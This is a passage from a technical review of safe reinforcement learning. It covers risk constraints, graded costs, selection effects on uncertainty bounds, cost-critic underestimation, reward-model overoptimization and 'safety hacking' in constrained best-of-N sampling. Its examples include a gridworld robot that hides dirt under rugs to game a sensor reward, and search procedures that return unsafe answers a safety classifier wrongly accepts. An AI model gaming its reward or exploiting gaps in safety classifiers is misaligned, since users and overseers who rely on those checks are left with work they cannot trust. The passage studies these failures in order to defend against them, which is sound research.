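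A robot can't multiply its behaviour in this way, and costs in a CMDP can't be negative, so good runs don't cancel bad ones within the tail. The finance result is therefore weaker evidence against CVaR limits on robots. The remedies from finance have counterparts in safe reinforcement learning. Armstrong shows that a limit can work if it weights large losses more than proportionally. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) shows that both measures regain their effect when they are imposed throughout the trading period instead of once.

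### Yes-or-no costs and graded costs

CVaR can distinguish a scrape from a crash only if the cost function gives them different costs. The navigation costs in Safety-Gymnasium count violations, so a cost of 500 means the agent spent a long time in violation, not that it collided with great force. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains a robot's speed as a quantity but keeps the navigation cost at 0 or 1, because navigation is harder to quantify.

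A newer benchmark grades some position costs as well. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offer eight simulated tasks with five types of constraint, on hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries. Their costs per time step take three forms:

| Form | What the policy pays | Where CRAX uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | A fixed amount for any violation | Hitting a solid obstacle, exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted foot, leaving the permitted region |
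| Proportional | An amount that grows with the excess | Rising above a height limit, entering a round hazard zone, exceeding a speed limit (optional) |
| Squared | An amount that grows with the square of the depth | Stepping into a hazard on a path |

The benchmark's easiest setting for a humanoid robot is a speed limit of 1.41 m/s. With a budget of 25, a fixed cost of 1 for each step above the limit allows 25 such steps at any speed, so a policy rewarded for distance should run as fast as it can during those steps. A proportional cost of 1 per m/s above the limit, charged at each step, allows 25 steps at 1 m/s above the limit or 250 steps at 0.1 m/s above it, and the extra distance is the same.

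A squared cost penalises mild violations far less than severe ones. A foot that lands a tenth of the way from a hazard's edge to its centre incurs a hundredth of the cost of one that lands at the centre, so 100 such steps add up to the same cost as one step at the centre. This weighting works well if grazing the hazard does no harm. If any contact is harmful, the designer has to start the cost before the true limit, which reintroduces a margin.

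Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods, but only with expected-cost budgets, and they did not compare yes-or-no and graded costs on the same task. On the easiest versions of the height and path tasks, even a policy trained without a constraint finished within the budget, so the constraint was inactive. We can therefore learn little from those results about how an optimizer exploits a graded cost.

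### A cost that lists known exploits

Designers can also assign a cost to particular behaviours they already recognize as cheating. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated room of 25 cells, with a bin and four dirty cells. A robot can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The training reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot is rewarded for hiding dirt as well as for removing it. Trained on this reward alone, the robot covered two cells and delivered no dirt to the bin.

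Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered cell and 1 for dirt the robot still held at the end, with a fixed multiplier of 2. The new policy covered no cells and delivered 2 of the 4 units. Its sensor score was still 23, so Osei could not have told the two policies apart by score alone.

The experiment used one fixed layout. Besides the change in cost, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the constraint alone.

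In this room, the cost measures the gap between apparent and real cleaning exactly. Dirt that disappears from the sensor's count is under a rug, in the bin or still with the robot, so

$$\text{cells that stop looking dirty} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

For the second robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. A hard cap on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any sensor score, but only if the list of exploits is complete. If the robot could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, the left side would rise with no delivery and no cost.

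The remaining cost of 1 comes from a unit that the robot picked up and never delivered, although Osei's discussion describes the final policy as free of this behaviour. The timing of the penalty may have contributed, because it applies only at step 40 and training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. A pickup 14 or more steps before the end gains 1 immediately and loses less than 1 in discounted penalty, so it raises the discounted return even without a delivery. Osei instead attributes the leftover dirt to inefficient movement near the edges of the room.

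### What the stricter rules cost

A designer can also limit the cost of every run, rather than the average cost or the probability of exceeding a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this rule as a cumulative cost that stays within the limit with probability 1. With a limit of 25, the rule excludes the policy whose cost reaches 500 in rare runs but accepts the one whose cost is 25 every time. State-by-state constraints instead apply a limit at each time step. They can allow a higher total, since a limit of 1 per step permits a cost of 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

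Chemingui and colleagues compared several rules on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. The table gives the share of runs within the budget during the last fifth of training, and the average reward in those runs. The robot drives to targets among hazards in the goal task and circles inside a boundary in the circle task.

| Method | What it limits | Goal: within budget | Goal: reward | Circle: within budget | Circle: reward |
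|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Average cost | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| EVO | Extreme costs | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
| Sauté | Cost of every run | 56% | 14.3 | 99% | 41.3 |
| Simmer | Cost of every run, with a budget that changes during training | 86% | 12.3 | 92% | 40.8 |
| SteinGate | Distance from an acceptable cost distribution | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

Protecting against extreme costs reduced reward by 6 percent on the circle task and 81 percent on the goal task, compared with the average-cost method. The shares of runs that stayed within budget don't measure how far the other runs exceeded it.

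Sauté gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. In principle this keeps every run within budget, but 44 percent of runs on the goal task exceeded it. Tomilin and colleagues, who tested average cost instead, found that their version of Sauté met the budget in only 25 percent of the combinations of task and difficulty. A plain Lagrangian method met it in 96 percent but seldom earned the highest reward.

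Tetteh and Fleming had less success on the same goal task. They tried four families of stricter constraint, including CVaR penalties, a remaining-budget input and a state-by-state estimate of whether the robot could still avoid a violation. As the penalties grew, reward fell toward zero, but cost in the worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130. They judged success by a stricter standard than the share of runs that complied, and they trained for 1 million steps, while Chemingui and colleagues trained for 10 million. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

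On three of four running tasks with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming's own controller kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget in every training run. CVaR may not be the reason, because a version that penalized average cost did equally well on the two tasks where they compared the methods. They suggest that the task matters more. A simulated runner can earn a high reward while staying below the speed limit in nearly every episode, but on the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward.

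A margin also reduces reward more as the cost budget shrinks. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the budget of a Lagrangian method from 25 to 15, the method lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the budget from 25 to 35.

Chance constraints are expensive in data. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on violations throughout training, provided that each policy update uses enough runs. One of their two conditions on the number of runs $N$ is

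$$N \ge \frac{2B^2\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a single run's score, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated sampling error and $\delta$ the accepted chance that an update's estimates miss that tolerance. For a yes-or-no score with $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires about 88,000 runs per update. The other condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy. Their humanoid and drone policies worked on the real machines, but the training did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

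A thin margin needs more data still. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, analyse problems with finitely many states and actions. For each pair of a state and an action, they show that the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward and $\rho$ is the margin in probability. If the rule allows violations in 5 percent of runs and the algorithm's benchmark is the best policy that violates in at most 4 percent, $\rho$ is 0.01. Halving $\rho$ to 0.005 quadruples the second term, while a larger $\rho$ excludes more high-reward policies from the benchmark.

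Even with enough data, finding the best policy under a chance constraint can be computationally hard, and Lu and Yi assume a solver that can find it. Their algorithm tightens the permitted probability by three quarters of $\rho$ before searching. If no policy passes the tightened test, the algorithm returns "unresolved" and the designer has no policy to deploy.

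## Uncertainty bounds and the effect of selecting the best-looking policy

A cost budget allows rare, severe runs even when each policy's average cost is known exactly. Usually the training program has only an estimate of that average, from a limited number of runs or from a neural network. To account for the error, the designer uses an uncertainty bound, which is the estimate plus two or three times the typical size of its error. That multiple is based on how often a single estimate is badly wrong, but training compares a very large number of estimates and keeps policies whose estimates are low enough to pass.

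### A thousand unsafe policies and one test

Suppose that the budget is 25 and that a designer has 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true cost of 27. All of them are unsafe. The estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and a candidate passes if its estimate plus two standard deviations is at most 25. To pass, an unsafe candidate needs an estimate of 21 or lower, three standard deviations below its true cost. The probability of that is about 0.13 percent. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 passes is

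$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{1000} \approx 0.74$$

A designer who searches the whole list therefore has a 74 percent chance of finding a policy that passes, and any such policy has a true cost of 27. This is an example of the selection effect, in which an option chosen because its estimate looks good has, on average, an estimate that is too favourable. The estimates are unbiased before selection, since the average of all 1,000 would be close to 27, and the bias comes from keeping only those that pass.

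Most searches also include safe policies. Suppose that 500 candidates are safe, with a cost of 15, and the other 500 are unsafe, with a cost of 27 and higher rewards. Nearly all the safe policies pass, along with an average of 0.7 unsafe policies per search. Picking a passing policy at random would yield an unsafe one about 0.14 percent of the time. An optimizer picks the passing policy with the highest reward, so it picks an unsafe one whenever at least one passes, which happens in 49 percent of searches.

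This is margin exploitation, as in the warehouse, but the warehouse error was tied to a location and would recur on every trip. In this case the error comes from luck in the test runs, so new runs of the selected policy would probably reveal it.

The 74 percent depends on independent errors. If all 1,000 candidates shared a single error, they would pass or fail together, and the probability would stay at 0.13 percent. Successive policies in a training run resemble each other, so 1,000 of them provide fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a false pass. A policy only slightly over budget is more likely to pass by chance. At a true cost of 25.5, about 12 candidates in 1,000 would pass, though each would do less harm.

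### Guarantees for one policy and for all of them

The test in this example has a pointwise guarantee, which means its bound holds with a stated probability for one policy that the designer fixed before seeing the data. For such a policy, the true cost is at most the estimate plus 4 with 97.7 percent probability. This guarantee doesn't cover a policy that the same data helped to select. A uniform guarantee does, because it holds with a stated probability for all candidates at once.

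The simplest way to get a uniform guarantee is to add up the failure probabilities. If each of 1,000 bounds fails with a probability of 0.005 percent, the probability that any of them fails is at most 5 percent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this argument for a program that draws $K$ answers from a language model and keeps the one that automated judges score highest. Applied to costs, and assuming that the estimates have no constant bias, their result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

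$$\text{true cost} - \text{estimate} \le \sqrt{2v\ln(K/\delta)}$$

where $v$ describes the spread of the errors and equals their variance if they follow a bell curve. In the example $v$ is 4. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the required margin is 4.9 for one candidate, 8.9 for 1,000 and 11.6 for a million. Searching a thousand times harder, from 1,000 candidates to a million, adds only 2.7 to the margin.

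The larger margin still excludes many safe policies. With 1,000 candidates, an estimate must be 16.1 or lower to pass. A policy with a true cost of 20 passes the original test 69 percent of the time and the uniform test less than 3 percent of the time.

The formula holds even when the candidates' errors are dependent, provided that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$. A search may also use earlier estimates to choose new candidates, as long as each new candidate's error still meets this condition given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab exclude training in which the policy and its evaluator evolve together, because the condition can fail there. Reinforcement learning often trains the two together. It also moves through a continuum of policies rather than a list, so $K$ has no obvious value.

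### Traders under an estimated risk limit

Basak and Shapiro's investor exploited a risk limit that used the true probabilities. A bank has to estimate value at risk from past prices, which adds the selection effect. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, point out that traders often understand the errors in these estimates. Such traders can choose positions whose risk is underestimated, and so take more risk than their limit permits.

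The bias arises even when a trader doesn't know about the errors and simply uses the estimated covariance matrix, a table of how asset returns vary together, to pursue some objective. A trained policy is more like this trader than one who knowingly exploits the errors. Ju and Pearson modelled three kinds of trader motivation and behaviour, and risk estimates were systematically too low under all three, sometimes by a large amount. They also suggest a way to correct the estimates, but since they measured the bias separately for each kind of behaviour, a correction presumably needs an assumption about how the trader optimizes.

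MacRae and Watkins, in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, illustrate the bias with a golf tournament. The winner is probably a good player but was probably also lucky that day, so the winning score is a poor forecast of the next round. Luck matters more when there are more competitors, fewer rounds or players of similar ability.

One extreme test used five years of monthly returns for 50 currencies to compute the portfolio with the lowest historical volatility. Its volatility was 0.26 percent in the data used to select it and 7.43 percent in later data, about 29 times as high. Changes in exchange-rate regimes may have contributed, but general turbulence is an unlikely explanation, because the volatility of the highest-volatility portfolio rose only from 51 to 52 percent. In artificial data with no regime changes, the estimate was about 30 percent too low with ten observations per asset. With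 two observations per asset, true volatility was typically 2.5 to 3.5 times the estimate.

These portfolios show the worst case because they minimized estimated risk directly, while a trader or a policy maximizes reward within a risk limit. MacRae and Watkins argue that bonuses push traders toward this worst case anyway. If the risk system underestimates the danger of one trade, every trader in the company tends to take it, and supposedly separate portfolios then lose money together. More recently, Danielsson found that banks can still easily and deliberately underreport value at risk without violating regulations.

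### How training comes to underestimate cost

In reinforcement learning, selection also happens during training. Many algorithms train a second network, the cost critic, to estimate the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces how the critic's errors lead to violations in two steps.

Whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, the policy update favours actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9.

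Second, bootstrapping spreads the error. The critic's training target for each step is the cost recorded there plus the discounted value of its own estimate for the next step. If the next estimate is 1 too low, the target is too low by 0.99 at a discount factor of 0.99. The shortfall grows if the policy also chooses between two noisy estimates at the earlier step. If each choice adds another error of 1, the shortfall would reach about 9.6 over ten steps. Real errors are less regular, and new data gradually correct them because the policy keeps returning to actions whose costs are underestimated. In a simulator these corrections only use computing time, but on a real robot each one may require a real violation.

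Wu and colleagues explain that an error in estimated cost does more damage than an equal error in estimated reward. Reward estimates can all be wrong and still rank the actions correctly, which is enough to improve the policy, but the cost estimate has to be compared with a fixed limit. If a policy has a true cost of 27, the critic estimates 24, and the limit lies between them, an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier from this estimate lowers the penalty when it should raise it.

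Wu and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the soft actor-critic algorithm. The method is off-policy, meaning it learns from stored data collected by earlier versions of the policy. On two tasks, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test runs of the current policy. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

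Their remedy was an uncertainty bound. They trained several cost critics on the same data, with the same architecture but different initial weights, and used

$$\hat Q_{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean of the critics} + k \times \text{their standard deviation}$$

With $k = 2$, this was approximately an upper bound on the true cost in both tasks, and the policies kept to the limit better. A large $k$ also rules out good policies, so the final algorithm, CAL, uses $k = 0.5$ on these tasks and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the overrun. This penalty keeps the policy from oscillating around the limit, so data accumulate near the final policy, the critics' estimates converge there, and the margin shrinks. For example, at $k = 2$ and a limit of 25, a standard deviation of 3 across the critics' estimates holds their average to 19, while a standard deviation of 0.5 allows 24. The smaller margin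 is efficient if the estimates converge because they are accurate.

### Raising the estimate where it is too low

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in methods that learn only from the current policy's own data. They compared the critics' cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 runs, for the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues and for CPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost during training, so stale data can't be the only cause.

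MICE stores states in which the policy recently incurred a cost. When the robot enters a state similar to a stored one, MICE adds a cost to the critic's training target. A scaling factor raises this added cost when the critic has been underestimating costs and lowers it when the critic has been overestimating them. MICE checks for these errors by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs the current policy actually incurs.

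The experiments tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, all with a cost limit of 25, for 10 million steps and with six random seeds. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It was about as safe there as Sauté and Simmer, which limit the cost of every run, and earned more reward. In one running task, the PID Lagrangian method earned more than MICE, but only by exceeding the cost limit.

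They also replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, which acts as a uniform margin. All three constants lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. One likely reason is that adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change which action has the lowest estimated cost. If the critic underestimates the cost of a shortcut, the shortcut keeps its advantage over the alternatives. A margin concentrated where costs have occurred can remove that advantage.

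MICE can store only costs that the software records, and in these simulations the recorded costs were exact. In the warehouse's dim corridor the recorded cost is zero, so MICE would never add the corridor to its memory. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy and suggest storing states with a high expected total cost instead. This would average out random errors but would not correct for a sensor that always overestimates distance.

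*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that learns from stored data. It has several critics that each predict a distribution of future costs instead of one number. On tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q pools the predictions and discards the lowest ones, which raises the cost estimate. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, it keeps all the predictions and trains the policy against an average from the upper end of the distribution. During exploration, it shrinks an experimental change of action if the change would take the estimated cost over the limit.

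On four simulated robots with a cost limit of 5 per 1,000 steps, COX-Q earned high rewards, had nearly zero cost in tests and mostly stayed within the limit while collecting data. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, it earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and its costs eventually fell below the limit. Early in training, its critics still underestimated cost, and the policy exceeded the limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimating cost, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

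They also trained policies to drive a simulated car through traffic and tested each policy in 2,000 runs per scenario. The comparison included ORAC, a 2025 method that explores optimistically without limiting the cost incurred during data collection. In this comparison, ORAC used COX-Q's critics.

| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Runs that timed out, all three | Collisions and road departures in training, all three |
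|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 331 | 183 | 195 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 | 33 | 55 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q's collision rate was slightly over half of CAL's in each scenario, and unlike ORAC, it did not tend to leave the overtaking task unfinished. However, CAL had fewer accidents during training. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

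No method came close to meeting the nominal cost limit of 0.01. A collision, leaving the road or a severe traffic violation each had a cost of 10, so the limit allowed about one such event in 1,000 runs. COX-Q's average undiscounted cost was roughly 0.5 when overtaking, 0.07 at the intersection and 0.1 at the T-junction. Li and colleagues set the limit this low to make the car reduce its risk as far as it could, so exceeding it isn't evidence of exploitation. But the results do show that a pessimistic estimate can reduce accidents considerably without enforcing the designer's limit.

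### What disagreement can't detect

Wu and colleagues set their margin by how much several networks' outputs differ. This difference takes little computation to measure and tends to be large where data are scarce. Whether it is a sound margin depends on how the networks' errors are related.

Afrin and Shihab split the error of each judge $j$ into a part $c$ that all judges share, called common-mode error, and a part $u_j$ of its own. With $J$ judges and independent parts,

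$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average. Averaging reduces the individual errors and leaves the shared one untouched. Disagreement contains only the individual errors.

Suppose that five cost critics share an error with a standard deviation of 2, and that each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of about 2.05, but the standard deviation across the critics is only about 0.9. If the designer sets the margin at twice that spread, or 1.8, they expect the true cost to exceed the bound about 2 percent of the time, but it does so about 19 percent of the time, even before any selection. With a hundred critics, the error of the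 average would still have a standard deviation of about 2.

A uniform guarantee doesn't fix this if $v$ is estimated from disagreement. A designer who assumed independent errors would set $v$ to 0.2 and get a margin of 2.0 for 1,000 candidates. The correct $v$ is 4.2, which gives a margin of 9.1.

More careful analysis of the same scores can't recover the missing part. Suppose five critics give estimates close to 22. The policy's true cost may be 22, with no shared error, or 27, with every critic about 5 too low. The outputs are identical in both cases, and so is any statistic computed from them. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, judges' scores aren't enough to identify an error that all the judges share without outside evidence or further assumptions. In the warehouse, every log entry from the corridor shows a clearance of 1.5 m, so five networks trained on the robot's logs would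 all predict that the corridor is safe, and logs from more trips would make them agree more closely.

If an outside reference measurement has random errors, they also look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. A second reference can help distinguish them if the two references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because only the judges' shared error will appear in comparisons with both references. For a robot, the references might be a ceiling camera and a laser scanner. Good references are harder to find for language models. Two held-out reward models (networks trained to predict which answers people prefer) had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

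Ensembles still help when judges don't share all of their errors. Afrin and Shihab compared all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges, with each panel selecting from up to 32 answers to a mathematics problem. Compared with single judges, the five-judge panel raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points and clearly reduced how far the winning score overstated quality. Penalizing disagreement did not detectably select more correct answers than a plain average. The test was narrow because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems. In a separate audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

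### What pessimism improved

In 2023, two groups working on language models encountered this problem while studying ensembles of reward models. Optimizing a language model against a single reward model eventually makes its answers worse while the predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on data labelled by a large one, which they treated as the truth. They mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate disagreement between human raters. In one experiment, a program generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Two pessimistic scores, the lowest of the five and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, prevented overoptimization entirely. Final quality was up to about 75 percent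 higher than with a single reward model. Simply averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization with the noisy labels.

With reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the policy's starting behaviour. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Pessimism therefore allowed the policy to move further from known behaviour before its score became misleading.

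Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with preference data from real people. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared their initial training on general text and differed only in later preference training with ensembles whose models were trained separately from the start. When selecting the best of several summaries, the fully separate ensemble beat the original model on 90 percent of prompts, the partly shared one on 87.3 percent and a single reward model on 85.3 percent. Less shared training gave better results, as the split into shared and individual error would predict.

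Even the fully separate ensembles failed to prevent five habits that every member rewarded. For example, lists made up about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data, but about half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushed answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

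The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so any mistake that it passed on to the small models counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues judged answers with two evaluators and found more reward hacking with the one that had not been trained on the same preference data.

Pessimism also improved offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first trained a model to predict the next state, then trained the policy inside that model with the reward

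$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$. If $u$ is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return of any policy. This would be a uniform guarantee, so selection could not break it.

The guarantee requires a large penalty, however. Under the mildest assumption in the paper, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities then carries a penalty of 0.99, nearly as large as the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated $u$ from the variance that their learned models predicted, a heuristic that may underestimate the true error. MOPO still substantially outperformed earlier methods on standard tasks. This is good evidence that the penalty steers policies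 away from many of the model's errors, but it doesn't establish the bound.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) replaces the penalty with a choice among models. Its method trains a pool of models, keeps those that predict the lowest future reward at each step, and gives the most pessimistic ones the greatest weight. The method outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks, but its guarantee depends on how likely the ensemble is to contain the true dynamics. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100. Yet if there is a 1 percent chance that the ensemble omits the true dynamics, and the nearest model is then off by 0.1 in probability, the bound allows the predicted return to exceed the real one by about 1,960.

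Lin and colleagues argue that good data coverage and a large pool of models make the condition easy to satisfy, which is plausible for behaviour similar to the records. But a policy that finds new behaviour goes beyond what the records cover, and training more models on the same records doesn't extend that coverage.

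## Learned safety classifiers under search

Some programs draw many answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest reward score. To avoid harmful answers, developers often add a safety classifier, a second network that scores how safe each answer is, and discard answers that score below a threshold. The classifier sometimes accepts a harmful answer, and the program selects that answer if it has the highest reward score among those accepted.

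### Filter first, then rank

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this procedure, which they call constrained best-of-N. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. It draws $N$ responses independently from the language model.
2. It discards every response with a safety score below a threshold $b$.
3. It returns the remaining response with the highest reward score, or nothing if none remains.

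Let $g^*(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is really safe and 0 if it isn't, and let $\hat g(y)$ be the classifier's score, between 0 and 1. The true constraint is $g^*(y) = 1$ and the enforced constraint is $\hat g(y) \ge b$. *Safety hacking* occurs when the returned response $\hat y$ meets the enforced constraint and breaks the true one:

$$\hat g(\hat y) \ge b \quad \text{and} \quad g^*(\hat y) = 0$$

Returning nothing doesn't count as a failure. Raising $b$ from 0.5 to 0.95 adds a margin, in the form of a threshold rule.

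This definition covers more than margin exploitation. With $N = 1$, the reward model has only one response to rank, so an unsafe response that the classifier accepts is an ordinary classifier error. Only the failures that the ranking adds are margin exploitation. Wachi and colleagues use two terms for this distinction. *Contamination* is the presence of unsafe responses among the accepted ones, and *amplification* is the extra probability of returning them because the reward model ranks them highly.

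### How 1 percent becomes 63 percent

Suppose that 1 percent of samples are unsafe, pass the classifier and have a higher reward score than any safe response. The system then fails whenever the batch contains at least one of them, which has probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

This rises from 1 percent for a single sample to 10 percent for 10 samples, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500, even though the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

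Usually the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlap. For any reward level $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The system must fail if no safe sample exceeds $t$ and at least one unsafe sample does, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safety hacking}) \ge \big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

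In the 1 percent case, $t$ is the highest score of any safe response, so $\Psi_A(t)$ is 0 and $\Psi_B(t)$ is 0.01.

Failure becomes certain as $N$ grows if there is a sequence of levels $t_N$ for which

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$$

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe samples above the level. The condition therefore requires a level that more and more unsafe samples exceed, while the chance that any safe sample exceeds it approaches zero. Wachi and colleagues prove that this happens when the true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors have bell-curve tails that are wider for unsafe accepted responses than for safe ones.

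The condition is hard to meet, because even if unsafe responses were ten times as common as safe ones at every high score, the failure rate would level off near 10/11, or 91 percent. If they were a tenth as common, it would level off near 9 percent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding result for correct and incorrect answers. When a system returns the top-scoring answer, its success rate converges to the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. If it instead picks at random among accepted answers, its success rate converges to the share of accepted answers that are correct.

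Failure can be nearly certain even when average error is low. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses, where the model produces the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$. The unsafe response barely passes the classifier, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average errors of both networks approach zero, but $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ samples are still enough to cause failure with probability $1-\delta$. If the classifier is wrong about one response in 10,000, about 30,000 samples give a 95 percent chance of failure. The example proves that this can happen, but not that real networks behave this way.

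### A simulation with three kinds of response

To isolate amplification, Wachi and colleagues simulated samples that each had a 0.39 probability of being safe and accepted and a 0.01 probability of being unsafe and accepted. The rest were correctly rejected. Safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The learned reward was the true reward plus bell-curve noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

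With one sample, the failure rate among runs that returned a response was 0.023, close to the 0.025 share of accepted responses that were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, the failure rate was 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing at random among the accepted responses kept the failure rate near its one-sample value at every $N$.

A batch of 8,192 samples contains about 3,200 accepted responses that are safe and only 82 that are unsafe. But the highest learned reward is typically about 2.6 among the unsafe responses and about 1.5 among the safe ones, because the noise in the learned reward is wider for unsafe responses, which more than offsets their smaller number.

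The result depends on that noise. When both kinds of response had a standard deviation of 0.2, the failure rate fell to zero by $N = 32$, so more sampling made the system safer. When the standard deviation for unsafe responses was 0.6, the failure rate reached 0.697 at $N = 8{,}192$. The fivefold difference in the main simulation was an assumption that can be checked only against real reward models.

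### The same responses with two reward models

For the language-model experiment, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three public collections of adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The system accepted a response if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored it at least 0.95. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted responses. Nobody had established which responses were really safe, so the researchers treated the labels from a different classifier, part of the HarmBench test suite, as true.

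The system can return an unsafe response for two reasons. Either the batch contains no safe accepted response, or it contains one but an unsafe response has a higher reward. The table gives each cause as a percentage of the cases in which the system returned a response. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Safety classifier | Reward model | Samples | No safe alternative | Unsafe response outranked a safe one | Total failures |
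|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | either | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 256 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard | Skywork | 256 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
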